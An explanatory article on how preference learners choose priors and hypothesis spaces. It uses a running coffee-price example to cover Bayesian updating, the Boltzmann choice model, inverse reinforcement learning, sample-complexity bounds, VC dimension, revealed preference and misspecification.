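# The Prior Problem in Learning Human Preferences: How Complex Should Hypotheses About What a Person Wants Be?

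## Learning what a person wants from their choices

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, a program infers what people want from what they do, such as which product they buy, which of two answers they pick, or how they drive a car. Researchers study it because engineers find it hard to write down a goal that leads a machine to behave well in every situation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites this difficulty and surveys the kinds of behaviour that researchers have used as evidence of what people want. These include demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, pushing a robot off its path, and switching it off.

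Before the first observation, a learner must already have a set of hypotheses about what the person wants and a weight on each. The prior problem is how a designer should choose that set and those weights, and in particular how complex a hypothesis the designer should allow. Allowing only simple hypotheses may leave out what the person really wants, but if the designer allows every hypothesis, the evidence may never narrow the set.

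### The parts of a preference learner

An assistant might have to learn the most a person will pay for a cup of coffee, with prices in ten levels from £1 to £10. The person's maximum may differ across the 168 hours of the week. It might be higher on a cold Saturday morning than on a Tuesday afternoon in the office. The assistant sees offers at various prices and whether the person accepts them.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. In tasks with many steps, researchers call a rule that scores states or steps a *reward function*. In the coffee example, the utility of buying a cup is the person's maximum price for that hour minus the price on the board, in pounds, and the utility of walking away is zero. A *hypothesis* is one candidate for the person's utility function, here a full list of maximum prices for the week. The *hypothesis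 space* is the set of all hypotheses the learner can consider.

A hypothesis may refer to contexts and features. A *context* is any circumstance on which a preference may depend, such as the hour, who else is present or the other options on offer. A *feature* is a measured property of an outcome or a context, such as whether the day falls on a weekend. If the assistant has no clock, its hypothesis space cannot include any hypothesis about the hour.

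Three hypothesis spaces for the coffee drinker will come up repeatedly:

| Space | What one hypothesis states | Number of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| One-price | a single maximum for the whole week | 10 |
| Weekday/weekend | one maximum for weekdays, one for the weekend | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Hourly | a separate maximum for each of the 168 hours | 10 to the power 168 |

Each space in the table contains the one above it. Ten of the hundred weekday/weekend hypotheses have the same price for weekdays and weekends, so each is equivalent to a single price. The hourly space includes every list with one price for all weekday hours and one for all weekend hours.

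The *prior* is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence about the person. The *posterior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. The *support* is the set of hypotheses with a prior probability above zero. A designer can therefore rule out a hypothesis either by leaving it out of the space or by giving it a prior probability of zero, with the same effect on learning.

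### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann rule

Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. For a candidate utility function *u* and an observed choice *c*,

$$P(u \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid u)\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'} P(c \mid u')\,P(u')}$$

Here *P(u)* is the prior, and *P(c | u)*, the *likelihood*, is the probability that a person with utility function *u* would make choice *c*. The denominator adds up the same product over every hypothesis in the space, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

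Nothing in a utility function tells the learner how likely a person is to act on it. People misread the board, or are in a hurry. The learner needs a *choice model*, an assumed link from what a person wants to what they do, errors included, and this supplies the likelihood. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its utility:

$$P(c \mid u, C) = \frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta u(c')}}$$

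*C* is the set of options, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the Boltzmann rule by assuming that the person perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the rule exactly. Economists call this rule the multinomial logit, and for two options it is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it is still the standard choice model for learning from human feedback, and most methods use a single β for all the feedback. The paper proposes varying β where bias is likely.

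With β set at 2 per pound, a person whose maximum is £5 buys a £4 cup with probability 0.88 and a £6 cup with probability 0.12. At £5, buying and not buying are worth the same to them, so they buy half the time. "The most a person will pay" therefore now means the price at which they are as likely to buy as not.

Suppose the assistant uses the one-price space with a prior of one tenth on each price. The person accepts a cup at £4 and later declines one at £7. Multiplying the prior by the two likelihoods and rescaling gives about 29% each to £5 and £6, about 17% each to £4 and £7, and roughly 9% to the other six prices together. Two observations narrow the likely prices this much because, in this space, each choice is evidence about the person's price at every hour.

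Under the Boltzmann rule, adding the same constant to every option's utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Behaviour therefore cannot reveal the constant, and the convention is to set the utility of walking away to zero. The rule also assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on those two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this among the rule's theoretical properties but still argues for considering alternatives. A person violates the axiom if they prefer a £3 coffee to a £4 one, but prefer the £4 coffee once a £7 coffee joins the menu. To model this person, a learner that keeps the Boltzmann rule must let each coffee's utility depend on the rest of the menu, so its hypotheses become more complex to make up for a choice model that is too simple.

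What the person knew also matters. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted something else, perhaps a walk. *Misspecification* occurs when no hypothesis in the space, combined with the choice model, matches the real person.

### From single choices to sequences of behaviour

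Most behaviour is a sequence of decisions, in which a step may be worth taking only for what it makes possible later. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from such behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this task for Markov decision processes, which describe a task as a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they call degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the reward functions, they used a heuristic that selects the one under which the observed behaviour stands out most clearly from the alternatives.

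*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) kept the whole set of possible reward functions and assigned a probability to each. Its likelihood is a Boltzmann rule that replaces the utility of an option with the total reward a person can expect from taking an action and then acting optimally. The paper also narrowed the hypothesis space before any learning began by letting rewards depend on the state but not on the action, partly to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in a small sample for real patterns.

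Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors for different kinds of task. A uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every reward between two limits, suits a designer with no opinion about the rewards. Gaussian and Laplacian priors concentrate near zero and fit tasks in which most states hardly matter. A Beta prior concentrates at the low and high ends and fits tasks with a few valuable goals among many worthless states. An Ising prior, borrowed from physics, ties the rewards of neighbouring states to each other. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on simulated adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. Many details in these games make no difference to the reward. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. The Ising prior recovered the rewards clearly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors. The test favoured the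 Ising prior, since the researchers generated the games themselves and chose the prior with the structure of such games in mind. Still, the result is early evidence that assumptions about how the parts of a reward function relate to each other can matter more than assumptions about each part alone.

In a separate test on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method with a uniform prior beat Ng and Russell's algorithm, both in recovering the rewards and in acting on them. Perhaps the more lasting result is a theorem showing that Ng and Russell's method returns the single most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, provided the expert behaves optimally and the learner knows the expert's behaviour in every state. Some rule has to break the tie between reward functions that fit equally well, and that rule will generally act as a prior, as Ng and Russell's heuristic did,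 even if the designer didn't choose it as one.

A machine with a posterior over reward functions still needs a rule for choosing actions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner that will get no further evidence minimizes its expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and acting optimally for the average.

The *assistance game* puts the person and the machine in one model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee, though nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. In their game, only the person knows the reward function, but the machine's payoff is the person's actual reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn. Both know the prior. The paper proves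 that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the machine's belief about the reward function. The machine therefore needs the person's past behaviour only to update that belief, using the prior and the choice model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this structure. Its robot holds a Bayesian belief over candidate goals, starts from a prior that both players know, and updates after each human action.

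The assumption that people know their own reward function from the outset is strong. Hadfield-Menell has since worked on a version in which the person is still learning what they want. For example, someone from a place without tea or coffee may order one at random, and an assistant that treated this first order as a settled preference would keep serving that drink even if the person would prefer the other.

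### Wrong weights and missing hypotheses

In 2021 Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP, asked Hadfield-Menell how to think about the right prior for such a game. Hadfield-Menell said it depended on the purpose. A company with a large user base could fit the prior to data about its users. Someone analysing how badly an AI system might go wrong should consider the broadest set of possible utility functions they can and look for systems that do well on all of them. He added that existing analyses mostly lacked a rigorous account of where priors come from. He had come to see much of the question as being about which utility functions the set includes, and in particular which features they leave out. His example was Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted doing so.

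Filan argued that a Bayesian learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one whose support excludes the true hypothesis. He concluded that defining the support matters most.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence can overcome a low prior but not a prior of zero. Suppose the person's maximum is £5 all week and the prior gave £5 only half the weight of £6. Each time the person turns down a £6 cup, the odds of £5 against £6 rise by a factor of about 1.8 (0.88 divided by 0.5), so two refusals are enough to make £5 the more likely maximum. If the prior had given £5 zero weight, its probability would stay at zero after any number of refusals, because each update multiplies the existing weight. An assistant that considers only single maximum prices likewise gives zero weight to the possibility that a person pays up to £3 on weekdays and £6 at weekends. If that is what the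 person does, the assistant will settle on one figure, which has to be wrong for part of the week.

The argument for large hypothesis spaces is that each restriction assumes the person does not have a certain kind of preference, and no amount of evidence can correct that assumption if it is wrong. An assistant with the hourly space makes no such assumption about hours.

The case against larger hypothesis spaces starts with the prior, whose probabilities must sum to one. Spread evenly, they give each hypothesis a tenth in the one-price space, a hundredth in the weekday/weekend space, and one part in 10 to the power 168 in the hourly space. A yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses. Even if the person never made a mistake and the assistant always asked the most useful question, guaranteeing the right hypothesis would take 4 answers in the one-price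 space, 7 in the weekday/weekend space and 559 in the hourly space. At one offer a day, 559 answers would take about a year and a half. Later in the same conversation, Hadfield-Menell made the general point that a system needs a much larger space of possible reward functions if it is to be able to learn about features its designers missed, and that people then have to supply more information before the system is of any use.

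Filan's contrast is therefore less sharp in practice than in principle. Overcoming a factor of two in prior probability takes about one well-chosen answer, and a factor of 10 to the power 100 takes more than 300. A hypothesis that starts so far behind may as well be outside the prior's support for anyone who wants help soon.

The number of hypotheses does not by itself determine how hard it is to learn what a person wants, though. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses out of blocks in a game modelled on Minecraft. The assistant does not know which house the person has in mind, and there are over 10 to the power 400 possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. It can still help after watching the person place a few blocks, even with houses it never saw in training. The outline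 of a foundation is good evidence of where the walls will go, and the assistant's prior, learned from a collection of real designs, reflects this. By contrast, if all 10 to the power 168 price lists get equal weight, learning about one hour gives no information about the next.

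## Why a space that allows any preference in any context cannot be learned

Suppose the assistant uses the hourly space, gives every price list the same weight, and finds out the person's exact maximum for 100 of the 168 hours. It is £3 every time. Most people would now expect £3 in the next hour too, but the assistant still gives £3 the one-in-ten probability it had before the first observation.

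Counting the remaining lists shows why. The known prices leave 68 hours open, so 10 to the power 68 lists still fit the evidence. Take any hour the assistant has not observed, say Saturday at nine. The remaining lists divide evenly among the ten possible prices for that hour, and since every list has the same weight, each price keeps a probability of one tenth. In symbols, if θ<sub>h</sub> is the maximum price in hour *h*, the uniform prior is a product of separate priors, one for each hour. A choice made in one hour depends only on that hour's price, so for an unobserved hour *j*

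$$P(\theta_j = 3 \mid \text{choices in other hours}) = P(\theta_j = 3) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

The assistant learns nothing about the hours it doesn't observe, whichever choice model it uses. If the person makes more mistakes, it also learns more slowly about the hours it does observe. After a hundred hours at £3, it still gives a 70% chance that the person would pay £4 or more on Saturday at nine.

Giving every list equal weight is a strong assumption. Only 100 of the 10 to the power 168 lists follow a weekday/weekend pattern, so the assistant starts out almost certain that the person has no such pattern. Under this prior, the chance of finding £3 in all 100 observed hours was one in 10 to the power 100. A statistician who saw this would reject the prior. Bayes' rule can't do that, because it only moves probability between hypotheses, and here the lists with £3 in the remaining hours have no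 more weight than the lists without. Giving more weight to lists with a pattern would solve the problem, but the designer would have to decide in advance which patterns deserve it.

In the hourly space, each hour of the week recurs, so the assistant can eventually fill in the list. If the price also depends on the date, nine o'clock on Saturday 10 October 2026 has its own maximum, unrelated to the one a week later. Each dated hour occurs only once, so with independent uniform priors, the assistant's forecast for the next cup is the same after fifty years as on the first day.

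### Learning without bias

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, made the general argument in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He used "bias" to mean any reason for preferring one generalisation to another apart from its fit with the observed cases. Suppose a learner has to predict whether the person would buy a £4 cup at each hour, and its hypothesis space contains every possible assignment of yes and no to the hours. For any unobserved hour, each hypothesis that fits the observations can be paired with another that fits equally well and differs only in its answer for that hour. The remaining hypotheses therefore split evenly on that hour, whatever the person has done so far. A vote among them always ties, so a learner without bias can only look up the cases it has seen.

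David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) extends the point from voting to every method of learning. If we average over all possible assignments of answers to cases, counting each equally, every method has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. After seeing a hundred hours at £3, an assistant that predicts £3 does no better, on this average, than one that predicts £8.

The theorem proves less than it might seem to, because people's price lists aren't drawn uniformly from all possible lists, nearly all of which look random. A method that assumes people are regular will do well if they are. But it does well because its assumptions fit the people, and a cleverer algorithm can't make up for assumptions that don't.

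In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a worst-case result that doesn't rely on averaging. For any learner with fewer observations than half the number of possible cases, there is some assignment of answers and some distribution of cases for which its error rate will be at least one eighth with a probability of at least one seventh. For the £4 cup and 168 hours, this applies to any assistant with fewer than 84 observations.

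### How many observations a finite space needs

Restricting the hypothesis space makes learning possible again, and for a finite space there is a simple bound on the *sample complexity*, the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Suppose offers arrive at random and the assistant picks any hypothesis that fits all the responses so far. Call a hypothesis bad if it would mispredict more than a fraction ε of future offers. A bad hypothesis gets one random offer right with probability at most 1 − ε, and *m* offers in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is no more than *e*<sup>−εm</sup>. If the space *H* contains |*H*| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits all the observations is at most |*H*|*e*<sup>−εm</sup>. This chance is no more than δ if

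$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Blumer and colleagues gave this argument in *Occam's Razor* (1987). Setting ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 requires 95% confidence that the assistant will predict at least nine offers in ten correctly. At one offer a day, the bound is then about 53 observations for the one-price space (less than two months), 77 for the weekday/weekend space (eleven weeks) and 3,900 for the hourly space (almost eleven years).

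The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so each additional context with its own price adds the same number of observations, about 23. A designer can easily collect enough for two contexts but would struggle to for 168. If each dated hour is a separate context, *n* hours need about 23*n* + 30 observations by this bound, but at one offer an hour they supply only *n*.

The bound assumes that the right hypothesis is in the space and that the person always acts on it, but real coffee drinkers make mistakes. Without these assumptions, the standard bound for coming within ε of the best hypothesis in the space has ε squared in the denominator, and the three figures rise to about 1,200, 1,700 and 78,000. A separate impossibility result applies to a learner that must also work out what kind of mistakes the person makes.

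The bound also assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution as the offers the assistant will later have to predict, so observations from office hours don't guarantee good predictions about weekends. The assistant can also predict well without learning the highest price the person would pay. If every cup costs £1, all ten hypotheses in the one-price space predict perfectly, and the assistant never finds out whether the person would pay £5.

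Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed this last difficulty for a preference with a single parameter. In their main example, an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one has a loss of *c*, and failing to treat one who is has a loss of 1 − *c*, so the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. The number of decisions an observer needs to find *c* to within ε grows as 1/(*p*<sub>c</sub>ε), where *p*<sub>c</sub> measures how often the doctor sees patients whose probability of a heart attack is close to *c*. If every diagnosis is certain, *p*<sub>c</sub> is zero and the observer can't learn *c* from any number of decisions, even though the preference is a single number.

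### Shattering and the VC dimension

Counting hypotheses can exaggerate how hard a space is to learn. If the assistant measured prices in pence, the one-price space would grow from 10 hypotheses to about 1,000, even though a person with one maximum price would be hardly more complicated. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension avoids this problem by measuring the largest number of cases that a space can fit whatever the answers are.

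A hypothesis space *shatters* a set of cases if, for every possible pattern of answers to them, some hypothesis in the space gives that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the space shatters. The one-price space shatters a single offer at £5, since some maximum prices lead the person to accept and others to decline. It doesn't shatter an offer at £4 together with one at £6 because, mistakes aside, nobody with a single maximum price declines the cheaper cup and accepts the more expensive one. It doesn't shatter any other pair of offers either, so its dimension is one, whether prices are in pounds or pence. Each additional context with its own maximum price raises the dimension by one.

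| Space | VC dimension | Observations that suffice (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| One-price | 1 | about 53 |
| Weekday/weekend | 2 | about 77 |
| Hourly | 168 | about 3,900 |
| Dated hours, without end | infinite | no number suffices |

The last row follows from a theorem that *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) applies to preferences. A space is learnable if a single number of observations is enough for every person in the space and every distribution of offers. This is true if and only if the space's VC dimension *d* is finite, and the number needed then grows in proportion to (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε.

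Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, connect the VC dimension with testing theories. They imagine Alice, a theorist who designs an experiment to support her theory of choice, and Bob, a journal editor who suspects that no result could have counted against it. Bob is right if Alice's theory shatters her list of questions. The VC dimension is the length of the longest list that her theory shatters.

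If the theory is only that people have complete and transitive preferences, Alice's list can be any length, provided no option appears in two pairs. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, so it only constrains choices that share an option. Whatever the person picks from each of Alice's pairs, some consistent ranking agrees with all the choices.

Basu and Echenique then compare theories of choice under uncertainty. In expected utility theory, people assign probabilities to the possible states of the world and choose the option with the highest average payoff. Economists developed more flexible theories because many people avoid bets with unknown odds in ways that no assignment of probabilities can explain. With ten possible states, and people who care only about the average payoff, 11 observations are enough to make expected utility falsifiable. Choquet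 expected utility, a more flexible theory in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do, requires more than 250, and with twenty states more than 180,000. Max–min expected utility, another flexible theory, in which people consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by whichever set is worst for it, has an infinite VC dimension with three or more states. An economist who uses it to account for a real pattern in people's choices must therefore either restrict its parameters or know precisely how the choices on offer are generated.

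### What purchases reveal

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades under the name *revealed preference*. Suppose someone has £4 a day to spend on coffee and pastries and always values more of either. On Monday a coffee costs £1 and a pastry £2, and they buy two pastries. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and they buy two coffees. On each day they could have bought the other day's purchase for £2 and spent the remaining £2 on more coffee or pastries, so no single utility function that rises with both goods explains both purchases.

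Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that cycles of this kind are the only obstacle to explaining a finite set of purchases with a utility function. If there are no cycles, the purchases always fit a utility function that rises with each good and is concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less. So no finite set of purchases can show that a rational buyer's utility function is not concave.

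The conflict between Monday and Tuesday disappears if tastes may change overnight. We can give each day its own utility function, in which every good is worth its price on that day. Any purchase that uses up the budget is then among the best available. Because this explanation fits every shopper who spends the whole budget, it doesn't help predict what anyone will buy on Wednesday.

Even if context never affects what a person wants, their utility function may be impossible to learn. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, distinguish rationalising past purchases, which requires only a utility function that fits them, from learning, which requires one that also predicts future purchases. Methods in Afriat's tradition produce a utility function about as long as the list of purchases it explains, so they tend to overfit. Zadimoghaddam and Roth build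 on a result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra, who assumed only that a person prefers more of each good to less. The set of all such utility functions has an infinite fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for predictions that are quantities, so no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases under every distribution of prices and budgets. Beigman and Vohra also showed that learning becomes possible if the utility functions meet a condition that limits sudden jumps.

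Stronger restrictions on preferences sharply reduce the number of purchases needed to learn them. Zadimoghaddam and Roth consider linear utility functions, in which each unit of a good adds a fixed amount. When the supply of each good is limited, such a buyer starts with the good that offers the most value per pound spent, then moves to the next best until the money runs out. If they buy more tea than coffee when tea costs twice as much, tea must be worth at least twice as much to them. Their algorithm keeps upper and lower limits on the relative value of every pair of goods and tightens them with each purchase. The number of purchases it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

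*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduced this number to one proportional to *d*/ε for *d* goods and proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. With 100 goods, the new number is about 100 times smaller. Preferences for goods that someone only uses in fixed proportions, such as coffee and milk, are even easier to learn, because one purchase reveals the proportions.

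A known formula can make preferences over time much easier to learn. Chase and Prasad consider a person who chooses between plans that pay different amounts in each of *T* periods. If every period may have its own weight, the VC dimension is between *T* − 1 and *T* + 1, even if the weights must fall as the delay grows. In the usual models of discounting, one or two unknown numbers determine all the weights, and the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of *T*. Exponential discounting, for example, multiplies a payoff by the same factor for each period of delay. For 1,025 periods, by their argument, its VC dimension is between 10 and 13, compared with about a thousand for free weights. The learner must know the formula in advance, though, or it is no better off than with free weights. By the same reasoning, a coffee drinker's maximum could differ in every hour of the week and still be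 easy to learn if it followed a known curve with one or two unknown numbers.

When several circumstances matter in combination, the number of contexts multiplies. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether a friend is present, make more than a million combinations, and a fully general preference may assign a different value to each. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, by Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, describes the same problem in auctions, where *n* items make 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 bundles. A bundle can be worth more than its items are separately, like a flight to Hawaii and a hotel room there, or less, like flights to Hawaii and the Bahamas on the same day. In the worst case, allocating the items even approximately well requires bidders with general preferences to communicate an exponential amount of information.

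Zinkevich and his co-authors show that some structured preferences are much easier to learn. Suppose a formula gives the value of each bundle, uses each item once, and combines values only by adding them or taking the largest. Then it is enough to ask the person what each item and each pair is worth, because the value of a pair shows whether the formula adds the two items' values or takes the larger. For 20 items this takes 210 questions instead of 1,048,575. But they cite a result by Dana Angluin that if items may appear twice, the number of questions can become exponential again. A person's preferences may therefore be simple to write down and still very hard to discover by asking what particular bundles are worth.

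A restriction that sounds strong can also achieve little. *Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011) studies people for whom a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts, which excludes cases like the flight and the hotel. If the number of random examples grows only as a power of the number of items, *n*, a learner can estimate the value of most bundles only to within a factor of roughly the square root of *n*. For 100 items, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of about ten.

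### When to count two outcomes as different

Philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked what makes preferences rational. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), describes a man called Maurice who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences violate transitivity. Maurice can defend them by saying that staying at home seems cowardly to him when he has turned down a mountaineering trip, but not when he has turned down Rome. If these are two different outcomes, his ranking is consistent. From best to worst, it is: staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

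But if people may split outcomes like this whenever they want, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity, and Broome concludes that the axiom becomes empty. Transitivity likewise placed no constraint on the answers to Alice's questions, because no option appeared in more than one choice. Splitting an outcome by context is equivalent to letting the utility function depend on context, so a learner that may split outcomes without limit can fit anything the person does.

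Broome's answer is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The shame of refusing a challenge may meet this condition, while a difference in the date alone presumably does not. This would be a demanding restriction on a preference learner's hypothesis space. For example, being tired is a reason to pay more for coffee, but the fact that it is three in the afternoon is not in itself a reason. The assistant can tell the time but has no way to measure tiredness.

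Those who follow David Hume in thinking that reason can only criticise preferences for being inconsistent can object that decision theory starts from a description of the options that already includes everything that matters to the person. If cowardice matters to Maurice, it belongs in the description, and he doesn't have to justify caring about it. The axiom still has content, because what matters to Maurice is a fact about him that a theorist can't change to save the theory. This seems a fair defence of decision theory, but it doesn't help a learner that has only Maurice's choices as evidence, because the learner is trying to find out what matters to him. Broome's test has the opposite weakness, because a learner that applied it would give zero probability to preferences that some people have but nobody could justify, such as refusing to spend more than £2 on the thirteenth of the month.

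Philosophers also disagree about where the restriction should go. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the strategy of redescribing outcomes in three well-known cases where people's choices seem to violate the axioms. One is the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between lotteries conflict with expected utility theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. He notes that Baccelli and Mongin consider this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and allows that they may be right. Either approach needs a constraint that the axioms alone don't provide.

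### Holding tastes fixed

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a much blunter constraint in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. Their reason resembles Broome's worry about transitivity. An economist can explain any behaviour after the fact by saying that tastes changed, so the explanation has no predictive value.

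To make fixed tastes plausible, Stigler and Becker assumed that people want things like warmth or the enjoyment of music, and use goods, time and skill to produce them. Someone who listens to more and more classical music may have the same tastes as before, but practice has taught them to get more enjoyment out of an hour's listening. A person who pays £6 for coffee on a cold Saturday morning and £3 on a Tuesday afternoon may want warmth and alertness equally on both days, but pay less on Tuesday because the office is heated and there is a free coffee machine down the hall. An assistant that knew the temperature and the alternatives could use Tuesday's choices to make predictions about Saturday.

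The proposal helps only if the assistant can measure such circumstances or knows how they change. If skill and the cost of producing warmth are unobserved and may take any value on any date, they reintroduce all the freedom that Stigler and Becker removed from tastes. The learner then faces the same problem as with free weights in Chase and Prasad's model.

Tastes may also change. A person who drank coffee only for the caffeine may come to enjoy the flavour and start paying £6 for cups that used to be worth £3 to them. Stigler and Becker could describe this as a gain in skill with the same underlying tastes. For the assistant, the description matters less than whether its hypotheses include the change. If it has only the one-price space, it will settle on a single price for before and after the change, just as it would for someone who pays more at weekends.

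## What goes wrong when the space leaves out what matters

Suppose the person will pay up to £3 on weekdays and £5 on Saturdays and Sundays, and tells the assistant the exact figure every morning. The assistant assumes a single maximum price for the whole week, which can now be any amount in pounds and pence. Its choice model treats each day's figure as that maximum plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of £1.

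If the assistant starts with a flat prior, the most probable maximum is the average of the reported figures. Over a week that is (5 × £3 + 2 × £5) / 7, or about £3.57, which is wrong every day. After *n* days the posterior is a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of £1 divided by the square root of *n*. This is 38p after one week and about 5p after a year, by which time the assistant assigns a 95% probability to the maximum lying between £3.47 and £3.67. If it also estimates the size of the person's errors, it will conclude that they are typically about 90p, although the person reported every figure correctly.

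When the space leaves out the truth, the assistant's wrong answer depends on the choice model and on how often it hears from the person on each kind of day. If the choice model used a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does, the best estimate would be the median of the figures instead of the average. The assistant would then settle on £3 and be £2 too low every weekend. If it kept the normal model but heard from the person equally often on weekdays and at weekends, it would settle on £4. With the weekday/weekend space, either change would affect how fast the assistant learned but not what it learned in the end.

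The ten-price space from the original example does no better. Suppose the assistant sees only whether the person accepts or declines, under the Boltzmann rule with β at 2 per pound, and offers arrive evenly at every price from £1 to £10. The assistant comes to favour £4, and after a year of daily offers its odds for £4 over £3 are typically about 200 to 1.

### The hypothesis closest to the data

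Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits the process behind the data with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Let *p(c)* be the true probability of an observation *c*, and let *q<sub>u</sub>(c)* be the probability that hypothesis *u* gives it through the choice model. The divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q_u) = \sum_c p(c)\,\ln\frac{p(c)}{q_u(c)}$$

This is the average, over what really happens, of the logarithm of an observation's true probability divided by the probability the hypothesis gives it. It is zero if the two probabilities match for every observation, and positive otherwise.

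To see why it matters, compare two hypotheses *u* and *v*. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and after many independent observations the sum approaches *n* times its average:

$$\ln\frac{P(u \mid \text{data})}{P(v \mid \text{data})} \approx \ln\frac{P(u)}{P(v)} + n\,\big[D(p \,\|\, q_v) - D(p \,\|\, q_u)\big]$$

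The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the second term grows with every observation. In the long run, the posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis in the support with the smallest divergence, or on several if they tie. Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. With normal errors, the divergence is a constant plus a multiple of the average squared distance between the hypothesis and the daily figures, so it is smallest when the hypothesis equals the average of those figures.

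If some hypothesis has a divergence of zero, the theorem guarantees that the posterior will converge on a hypothesis that predicts perfectly. Otherwise it guarantees only the best available fit to the data, which can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the café charges £3.50 on weekdays and £4.50 at weekends, and the assistant buys whenever the price is below its estimate of the cup's value. With an estimate of £3.57, it buys every weekday, when the cup is worth 50p less than the price, and never at weekends, when the cup is worth 50p more than the price. The person loses £2.50 a week. With an estimate of £3, the assistant would never buy, and the person would lose nothing. With an estimate of £5, it would buy every day, for a net loss of £1.50 a week. Both estimates fit the data worse than £3.57 but leave the person better off.

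Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which predictions are almost perfect but the inferred values are wrong. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understands the goal could be right every time, but if it is slightly wrong about how the task leads to the goal, its accuracy might fall below 99%. Choosing between the two by accuracy would then favour the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that details of how the person works might reveal the goal, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure.

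The inference tolerates some kinds of error better than others. A wrong value of β, for example, can be harmless. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that if a learner picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, assuming twice the true β halves all the estimated weights and leaves the best action the same. But a wrong β can change the best action for a Bayesian learner that averages over its posterior, because β also sets how heavily the learner weighs the evidence relative to the prior.

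Mistakes about what the person could have chosen are more dangerous. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found that some of these mistakes do no harm on average, while others lead a robot to infer the opposite of what it should. If the person paid £5 at one café because the £3 café was shut, an assistant that assumes both were open will conclude that the person likes paying more.

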